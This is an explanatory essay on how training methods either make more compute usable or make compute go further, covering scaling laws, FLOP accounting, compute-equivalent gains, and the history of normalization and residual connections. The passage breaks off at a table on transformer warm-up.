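# Innovations that make more compute usable and innovations that make compute go further

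## What does it take to turn more compute into a better model?

AI developers can improve a neural network by training it with more computation or by using better training methods. Computation, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and it has grown enormously for the largest models since 2012. Some methods reach the same result with less compute. Others let developers use an amount of compute that they could not have used before, or that would have brought no improvement. Estimates of how much AI progress came from more compute and how much from better methods depend on this distinction, as do many forecasts. Both kinds of method change how a network is trained, a process researchers have measured most closely in language models.

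### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers using adjustable values called parameters. The parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the result to the next layer. Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind built in 2021, has 80 layers and 280 billion parameters.

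Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in the text. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of around 13.5%.

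Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of text through the network (the forward pass) and calculates the loss. It then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which is how steeply and in which direction the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. An optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, uses the gradient to move each parameter a small step to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so updates have to happen one after another.

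### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers count compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. For a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb. During the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so it adds four. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

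C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The rule leaves out some smaller costs, such as the work that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's figure. The rule also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so they use fewer operations than their size suggests.

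Applied to three language models of 2020 to 2022, the rule gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

Gopher and Chinchilla were designed to use about the same amount of compute in training, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better mostly because it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded from over 400 smaller training runs that developers should double the tokens whenever they double the parameters, which for Chinchilla meant about 20 tokens per parameter. The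 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where A and B are constants. E, which they put at 1.69, is the irreducible loss. Natural text is not fully predictable, and even an ideal predictor would often give the next word a probability well short of one, so no amount of training takes the loss below this floor. The term with N is the shortfall from having a model of finite size, and the term with D is the shortfall from finite training.

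If the developer splits the compute between N and D in the best way, the two shortfalls shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. The formula then reduces to one in compute alone (with a new constant A):

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

The difference L − E is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −α. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives the relation between α and the other two exponents, 1/α = 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, which gives α ≈ 0.15.

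For example, if the exponent α is 0.1, the floor is 1.9 and a model's loss is 3.0, the reducible part of the loss is 1.1. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which lowers it to 0.87 and the total loss to 2.77. Another tenfold increase lowers the total to 2.59. Halving the reducible loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the original compute.

The choice of 0.1 is close to what recent experiments give for transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.093 on small models and cites another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106. It attributes 0.154 to the Chinchilla work, which used different text and a different tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens). Small differences in this number matter a lot, because halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute at 0.154 and about 1,700 times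 at 0.093.

Some published exponents are lower still, largely because of how researchers treated the floor. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.05, but they fitted the total loss without a floor. They knew a floor must exist, because the entropy of language is above zero, but saw no sign that their models were near it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes the apparent conflict with Chinchilla's 0.15 to this difference. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the loss of six open Pythia models against parameters both ways, and leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. When there is a floor, the total loss does not follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, because it bends as it nears the floor.

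Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, and it varies with the text. Fits to different datasets range from 1.68 to 2.01. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 and found that other reasonable values changed their exponents little. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) mostly set the floor to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They report that this did not change their estimated rates of progress in practice.

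The law matters to developers because they can usually do only one training run at full size. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it is influential because the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small runs to predict large ones. But it is an empirical fit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula and found that its predictions got worse the further the predicted runs were from the runs used to fit it. At a large enough compute budget, nearly all of the predicted loss is the floor, so the formula no longer distinguishes good ways of allocating compute from bad ones, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes.

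Loss is also only a stand-in for what users want from a model, though a fairly good one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* uses the same power-law form to model how often systems solve benchmark problems.

### From a FLOP count to a training run

Training runs that use the same compute can end with different losses, because their developers chose different model sizes, learning rates or amounts of training text. When researchers fit a scaling law for loss against compute, they therefore keep only the best run at each level of compute. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for instance, the curve passes through the lowest loss found at each level. The scaling law therefore describes runs that worked, and a developer who buys ten times the compute gets the predicted improvement only if the larger run also works.

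A developer buys the use of chips for a limited time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, reports training its base model on eight Nvidia P100 chips for 12 hours, using an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 9.5 trillion operations per second for each chip. At that speed, the same eight chips would need about 240 years to perform the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla. Finishing in 90 days would take nearly 8,000 of them running constantly. DeepMind used other chips, so the true figures differ, but any run of this size has to be spread over a great many chips.

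More chips help only if they can work in parallel. Usually, each chip processes different texts from the same batch, and the chips pool their gradients before each update. Bigger batches keep more chips busy, but beyond a critical batch size, extra text improves the update less and less. Kaplan and colleagues estimated this size at one to two million tokens for their largest models. Chinchilla's batches held 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later, so its training needed at least 470,000 updates, one after another. If the steps within each update must also run one after another, adding chips stops helping.

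Training can also run out of memory. The chips have to hold the parameters, the gradients, the intermediate results of the forward pass and whatever records the optimiser keeps. At four bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters alone fill 280 gigabytes, more than any single accelerator chip of its day could store. Much smaller models run into the problem too. For their models above one billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues had to switch from Adam, the standard optimiser, to one that stores less.

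The remaining condition is stability. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and a step that is too large can raise the loss. If these errors compound, the run diverges, meaning the loss rises sharply and does not recover, and the developer has paid for compute that produced no model. The risk depends on the method as well as on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, at batch sizes above 128, while their standard recipe gave smooth results.

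None of these failures appears in a FLOP count. Two methods can need the same number of operations to reach the same loss, but one may be impossible to run at a hundred times the size.

### The LSTM and the transformer

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from comparing two architectures. The older is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network and the standard language model before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed set of numbers, the hidden state, from each token to the next. Learned gates control how much of the state to keep, erase or add to at each step. Everything the network retains of the earlier text has to fit in that state. Vaswani and colleagues point out that each state depends on the previous one, which limits how much of a sequence the chips can process at once.

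The transformer has no running state. Its central operation, attention, calculates for each position in the text how much weight to give every other position, then combines their contents using those weights. A small network then processes each position separately, and the model is a stack of such layers. In a language model, a mask hides later tokens from each position. Because the whole training text is known in advance, the chips can compute the predictions for all positions at once, though a finished model still writes new text one token at a time. Attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's grows in proportion to the length. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that an attention layer needs less arithmetic than an LSTM layer when the text has fewer tokens than each token's internal representation has numbers (512 in their base model).

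## What separates making more compute usable from making compute go further?

To compare two training methods, such as the LSTM and the transformer, researchers plot the best loss each one reaches against compute. Each method also has a usable-compute ceiling, the amount of compute beyond which developers cannot run it or its loss stops falling. A new method can improve on an old one by lowering the curve, raising the ceiling, or both.

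An efficiency multiplier moves the curve. It lets a developer reach the same loss with a fixed fraction of the compute, whatever the size of the run. If the new method has a multiplier of m over the old one, then

L_new(C) = L_old(m × C).

On a logarithmic compute axis, the whole curve shifts left by the same distance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses this picture in a 2026 essay and defines "effective compute" as actual compute times the multiplier. A developer who uses 10¹⁸ FLOP with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

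An enabling contribution raises the ceiling on usable compute or removes a plateau in performance, so that developers can benefit from additional compute that previously would not have helped. It may make no difference at amounts of compute below the old ceiling.

### A worked example

Suppose that an old method's reducible loss falls with a scaling exponent of 0.1 up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that compute beyond this ceiling brings no improvement. The table sets the reducible loss at the ceiling to 1.00 and shows the effect of adding a 3× multiplier, raising the ceiling to 10²⁰ FLOP, or both.

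| Compute spent (FLOP) | Old method | 3× multiplier | Raised ceiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The multiplier reduces the reducible loss to 3^(−0.1), or about 0.90, of its previous value at every budget. The raised ceiling allows 100 times the compute, and using all of it reduces the reducible loss to 100^(−0.1), or about 0.63, of its previous value. Together they reduce it to 300^(−0.1), or about 0.57. If the old method's best model had a total loss of 3.0, of which 1.9 was irreducible, the multiplier would lower the total to 2.89, the raised ceiling to 2.59 and the combination to 2.52.

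The raised ceiling improves the best possible model more than the multiplier does, but only for a developer who pays for 100 times as much compute. A developer with a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP gains nothing from it and would prefer the multiplier. The benefit of an enabling contribution therefore always comes from the innovation and the extra compute together, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

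Real ceilings are rarely this sharp. Returns usually shrink over a range of compute, so the ceiling depends on the smallest improvement a developer thinks is worth paying for.

### How much compute would the old method need?

The usual measure of a better method is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques applied after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance. The gain is C′/C, so if matching takes five times the compute, the gain is 5. Both C and C′ have to be the least compute that reaches the performance in question, because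 a wasteful baseline would inflate the result.

Davidson and colleagues expressed each technique's gain as a single number, calculated at the scale of the paper that introduced it. Gundlach and colleagues expressed the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method (the reference algorithm) with compute C. In the worked example, the multiplier has f(C) = 3 at every scale up to the old ceiling.

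For the raised ceiling, f(C) = 1 up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and is undefined beyond that. The old method cannot reach a reducible loss of 0.63 with any amount of compute, so there is no C′ from which to calculate the ratio. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the gain may be undefined, or informally infinite, because the old algorithm has plateaued. They cite Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who had pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match recent ones.

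Published rates of progress depend on the level of performance researchers choose as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks, reached about 63%, and the best models without additional training data reached about 87%. A developer can reach an easy target with an early method by using more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. At a hard target, an early method gains little from more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed nearly everything.

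Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They thought this probably understated progress, because their method gave no credit to AlexNet itself, the first system to reach that accuracy. They noted that comparing a new capability with what came before can produce a huge number with little meaning, and recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases.

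### Gains that grow with compute

Some innovations bring a finite gain that changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one algorithm doubles efficiency at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while another doubles it at 10¹⁵ and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. The two would look the same in experiments run only at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

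A scale-dependent gain appears whenever two methods have different scaling exponents. If the old method's reducible loss falls with exponent a and the new one's with a larger exponent b, setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b),

where k is a constant. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, which makes the gain proportional to C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

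This gain can grow but stays finite. The LSTM's reducible loss keeps falling along its own line, so enough compute would always let it match the transformer. But the formula leaves out the limit on how much compute an LSTM can use. If matching the transformer takes more compute than that, no developer can make up the difference, and the transformer has also made an enabling contribution.

Scale-dependent gains do not always grow steadily with compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues later advised them to increase parameters and text together. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the later advice, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. The formula gives a gain of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and about 7 at 10²³.

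A new method can also be worse than the old one at small scale, which makes the gain less than one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as an image-recognition network from 1989 and got poor results. They compare this to choosing between an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, but with a large constant factor, and one whose running time grows with the square of the size but needs less preparation. The first can be slower until the problem is large enough.

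Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a gain is constant or grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used earlier comparisons to estimate that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of about 2x. Forethought cites later studies that estimated gains of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain rises with compute, although their estimates conflict, since the larger gain is for the smaller run.

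### The same arithmetic in less time

A throughput gain lets the chips finish the same operations sooner, or with less memory. The FLOP count and the loss stay the same, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1, though training can take much less time and money. Hernandez and Brown report that algorithms cut the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition network, by a factor of 10. In a public contest for training to that accuracy, entrants cut the cost in dollars by a factor of 184. That saving came from better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and software that kept the chips busier.

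FlashAttention shows how hard it can be to tell the two categories apart. It orders the arithmetic of attention so that the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the algorithms that improve efficiency at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues place it outside FLOP efficiency because it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) counts it among the innovations that made more compute usable.

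Gundlach and colleagues are right about the FLOP count, and Patel and Han can be right about the effect. Suppose a developer has a fixed set of chips for 90 days, which limits the run to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Software that doubles the chips' speed raises the ceiling to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the same 90 days, and with an exponent of 0.1 the reducible loss falls to 0.93 of what it was. If divergence had stopped the run at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead, the same software would only have made it finish, or fail, in half the time.

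Mixing the two measures can distort an estimate. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues calculated its compute-equivalent gain as about 4.8, partly from the time each training step took. Sparse attention does save operations, but a ratio of step times also includes any difference in how fast the chips carry them out.

### Removing the innovation

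Based on these definitions, researchers can test which kind an innovation is by removing it, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much extra compute restores the result. They have to repeat this experiment, called an ablation, at several scales because one scale is not enough to tell the kinds apart.

| Kind of innovation | Extra compute needed to restore the result |
|---|---|
| Efficiency multiplier | A constant factor at every scale below the old ceiling |
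| Scale-dependent gain | A finite factor that changes with scale, usually growing |
| Throughput gain | None, but the run takes longer or needs more memory |
| Enabling contribution | Little or none below the old ceiling; no amount is enough above it |

Near the ceiling, an ordinary multiplier can look like an enabling contribution. In the worked example, removing the 3× multiplier from a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP raises the reducible loss from 0.90 to 1.00, and more compute cannot restore the result because the old method is already at its ceiling. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, tripling the compute exactly makes up for removing the multiplier. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart only by also testing well below the ceiling, where a multiplier still helps and a raised ceiling does not.

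Whether an innovation counts as enabling also depends on which other techniques the experimenters know. Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network, to learn without batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers. That result suggests normalization is an enabling contribution, but they made only a few attempts and suspected that carefully chosen starting parameters would have let the network learn without it. An innovation can be indispensable at first and stop being so once researchers find a substitute.

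Settings matter in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. When they used a batch size of 64 and settings that other researchers had recommended, the transformer needed only 1.67 times as much compute as one trained with the standard optimiser. They acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" settings might narrow other gaps too, including the one between LSTMs and transformers, because researchers have spent years tuning transformers at scale and have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

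The result also depends on the rest of the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of a modern transformer to older versions. Multiplying the efficiency losses measured separately predicted a combined factor of 3.55, but reverting all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Removing one part from a recipe built around it can exaggerate how much the part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

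### Where the distinction comes from

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez drew an early version of this distinction in a May 2018 post for OpenAI. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and attributed this mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They wrote that limits on parallelism had restricted how large a model could be and how much developers could "usefully" train it.

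"AI and Compute" divides the history of AI training into four eras. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics processors (GPUs) for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it counts used one to eight GPUs, and the largest runs used about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs and up to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Larger runs had limited value in those years because splitting each batch over more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, very large batches, faster connections between chips, and search methods that train many networks or play many games at once raised the limit on useful compute, at least for some applications.

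Some of that compute was spread across many networks. The post's figure for neural architecture search, for example, adds up the training of 12,800 small networks. The history therefore shows how much compute researchers could put into one result, which is not always the most they could use to train one model.

Hernandez returned to the subject with Brown in 2020, noting that a researcher with limited time is limited both by how many GPUs are available, which depends mainly on money, and by how many can work productively on the problem, which depends on science. Yet their breakdown of progress combined spending and parallelisation into one component, separate from algorithmic efficiency.

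Later writers drew the line in different places. Erdil and Besiroglu used AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between improvements that are better at any scale and improvements that adapt a method to bigger hardware. Sanderson and colleagues separated compute-independent advances, which help about equally at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at low compute and help greatly at high compute. Their scheme compares only the sizes of gains, so an advance that helps more as compute grows falls in the same class as one that achieves results the older method could not have reached at all. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued the innovations behind two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and put techniques for distributing a training run over many chips in their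 own category.

Patel and Han stated the distinction most directly when they wrote that the main contribution of model research was not necessarily to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP but "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". As developers increase the number of parameters, the length of the text and the number of chips, gradients grow or shrink out of control, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes too slow. Patel and Han argued that much of model research has removed or eased these constraints. They compared the result to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailboat but carries thousands of tons and stays upright in rough water.

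They offered this as an interpretation. Their experiment, on small models, measured how much compute better recipes and data save, but not how far each recipe could scale. Their list of innovations is also broader than the definition of an enabling contribution used here. It includes FlashAttention, techniques that keep training stable, and mixture-of-experts models, for which the published comparisons give finite gains of 2 to 20. For some of these innovations, the removal test would probably show a growing factor or a saving in time. For the others, it could confirm the claim only if it showed a ceiling.

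## Why did networks stop improving when layers were added, and what fixed it?

Before 2015, depth limited how much compute neural networks could use effectively. Adding layers is a simple way to use more compute, because each layer adds parameters and arithmetic. Beyond a certain depth, though, training either failed or produced a worse network than a shallower one. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers found three remedies: better starting parameters, rescaling the numbers that pass between layers, and paths that carry the input around the layers.

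### How signals shrink and grow

If each layer multiplies the typical size of the numbers in the forward pass by a factor β, then L layers multiply it by β^L. After 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the numbers to about 0.5% of their original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases them to about 117 times their original size.

The backward pass has the same problem. By the chain rule, the gradient for an early layer is the gradient at the output multiplied by the derivative of every layer in between. If each derivative is about 0.9, the first layer of a 50-layer network gets a gradient nearly 200 times smaller than the last layer's and hardly learns. Researchers call this a vanishing gradient. If the derivatives are above one, the gradient explodes, and the updates become so large that training diverges.

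### Better starting parameters

Developers choose how large a network's random starting parameters are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that most image-recognition networks of the time drew them with a fixed standard deviation, such as 0.01, and that networks started this way had trouble learning if they had more than about eight convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image). They calculated that in one such network, with ten convolutional layers, the gradient at the second layer was 1/17,000 of its proper size. The VGG team, which designed that network, had worked around the problem by first training a shallower network and using its parameters to start the deeper one.

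Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, had already asked why gradient descent from random parameters did so badly in deep networks. They proposed choosing the size of the parameters so that the variance of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. Each output y of a layer is a sum of n products, each of a parameter w and an input x. If these are independent and average zero, then

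Var(y) = n × Var(w) × Var(x).

Setting Var(w) to 1/n makes Var(y) equal to Var(x), so β is one. The backward pass gives the same condition with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs, and the usual version of the rule uses the average of the two numbers.

Glorot and Bengio's derivation ignored the non-linear step in each layer. Many networks use ReLU for this step, which replaces negative numbers with zero and on average halves the signal's variance. Under the older rule, this happens at every ReLU layer, so after 30 layers the signal's typical size is about 1/33,000 of its original value. He and colleagues compensated by doubling the variance of the initial parameters to 2/n.

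Their experiments fit this arithmetic. A 14-layer network ended with nearly the same error under either rule, 33.90% with the old one and 33.82% with the new. A 22-layer network trained under both rules but started improving sooner under the new one. A 30-layer network stalled completely under the old rule but trained under the new one. Better starting parameters let deeper networks train but made little difference to shallower ones.

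### Rescaling between layers

Starting parameters control the size of the signal only at the start, and every update changes the parameters. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that rescales the signal throughout training. For each number x that a layer calculates, the step finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number across the batch, and replaces x with

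a × (x − μ)/σ + b,

where a and b are learned parameters that let the layer return to another scale if that lowers the loss. Suppose that four examples give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation 2.24, so (x − μ)/σ gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the layer below had made all four values a hundred times larger, the result would be the same, so small factors can no longer compound from layer to layer.

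Ioffe and Szegedy said batch normalization was meant to reduce "internal covariate shift", their term for the way each layer's inputs keep changing as the parameters below it change. When they added it to the best ImageNet network of the time, the network reached the same accuracy in 7% of the training steps, an efficiency multiplier of up to about 14. They could also go well past the old accuracy, so batch normalization probably raised the ceiling too.

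The effect of batch normalization depends on the batch size, and it was not obvious how to use it in recurrent networks such as the LSTM. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed taking the mean and standard deviation over all the numbers in a layer for a single training example, so that the calculation does not depend on the rest of the batch and is the same in training and in use. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a history of the field, judged layer normalization less influential than batch normalization. The transformer, published a few months later, used layer normalization in every layer.

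### Deeper networks with higher training error

Once normalization and better starting parameters let networks with tens of layers start learning, researchers found that adding more layers could make them less accurate. The Microsoft team that had derived the 2/n rule studied this problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They trained two "plain" networks, with 18 and 34 layers, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Both followed the same design, with batch normalization after every convolution and starting parameters set by the 2/n rule. The 34-layer network used twice as much arithmetic per image but misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for the 18-layer network. Its error on the training images was also higher throughout training.

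Overfitting cannot explain this result, because the 34-layer network had higher training error than the 18-layer one. An overfitted network fits its training examples too closely, so it has low training error but does worse on new examples.

The 34-layer network should have been able to do at least as well as the 18-layer one. Copying the trained 18-layer network's layers and setting the 16 extra ones to pass their input through unchanged would give the same training error. So a solution at least that good existed, but gradient descent failed to find it. The extra layers used more compute without improving the network, and He and colleagues still saw the problem when they trained for three times as many steps.

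The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 50,000 for training. The training error of plain networks rose as their depth increased from 20 layers to 56, and a plain network with 110 layers got more than 60% of images wrong.

He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, because batch normalization kept the forward signal from dying out and they had checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the question to later research. Shrinking signals explain why earlier networks failed to start learning, but may not explain why these networks learned badly.

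### Carrying the input around the layers

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had already tried a remedy inspired by the gates of the LSTM. In a highway network, each layer calculates a gate t between 0 and 1 and mixes its result H(x) with its input x:

y = t × H(x) + (1 − t) × x.

When t is 0, the input passes to the next layer unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues trained highway networks with hundreds of layers using ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deepest had 900 layers. But He and colleagues objected that highway networks had not shown better accuracy at more than 100 layers.

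He and colleagues removed the gate and always added the input back:

y = x + F(x).

The layers now have to learn only F, the change to make to the input, so the design is called residual learning. If the best thing a group of layers can do is leave its input unchanged, gradient descent only has to push the group's parameters towards zero, which should be easier than learning to reproduce the input through several non-linear steps. The skip path, or residual connection, adds no parameters and requires only an addition.

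It also changes the gradient. The derivative of y with respect to x is

1 + F′(x),

and the 1, called the identity term, is there because the layer adds x back. (In a real network, which handles many numbers at once, it is an identity matrix.) Applying the rule from layer l up to layer L gives

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1}),

so the input of any early layer is itself one of the terms in the final sum, and the gradient at the output reaches that layer directly. Suppose that each of 50 layers has a derivative of 0.01. In a plain network, the gradient shrinks to 0.01^50, or 10^(−100), of its size. With skip paths, it changes by a factor of 1.01^50, or about 1.6.

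The protection holds only if each layer's contribution stays small. If each F′ were 0.9, the factor would be 1.9^50, or nearly 10^14. He and colleagues measured layer outputs and found them generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks.

### What the extra depth bought

To test the idea, He and colleagues added a skip path around every pair of layers in the 18-layer and 34-layer networks and changed nothing else. They then built deeper residual networks from groups of three layers, which need less compute per layer. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong. A multiply-add counts as two FLOP.

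| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Error without skip paths | Error with skip paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 billion | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | not reported | 21.43% |

The first two rows compare networks with and without skip paths. At 18 layers, removing the skip paths hardly changes the final error, though the network learns more slowly early in training. At 34 layers, removing them raises the error by 3.5 percentage points, and longer training does not fix this. Skip paths enabled networks of this design to benefit from added layers, although researchers have since found other ways to train very deep networks.

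The limit was on depth, and compute can go into other things, such as wider layers. The team's earlier network, from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, had no skip paths and at most 22 layers, but its error of 24.27% was slightly better than that of the 34-layer residual network in the table. Residual networks also made compute go further. The 152-layer network did less arithmetic per image than VGG's 16-layer network, which needed 15.3 billion multiply-adds and had an error of 28.07%. That difference cannot all be attributed to skip paths, because the two networks also differ in normalization and layer design.

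He and colleagues ran into another limit beyond 1,000 layers. On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% in the best run with 110, but rose to 7.93% with 1,202. Training still worked at that depth, since the 1,202-layer network's training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network. This time the cause was probably overfitting, because the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. The researchers had also left out stronger techniques for discouraging memorisation.

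### Normalizing before or after the block

Each layer of a transformer contains two blocks, attention and a small network, and each block has its own skip path. The original 2017 design adds a block's input x to its output F(x) and then normalizes the sum, LN(x + F(x)), which is called post-normalization. Later designs often use pre-normalization, which normalizes only the input to the block, x + F(LN(x)), and adds one more normalization at the end of the network. With pre-normalization, nothing rescales the skip path between the first layer and the last.

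Post-normalized transformers usually need a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first few thousand updates. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how much the warm-up matters by training small transformers to translate German into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

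| Normalization | Warm-up updates | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
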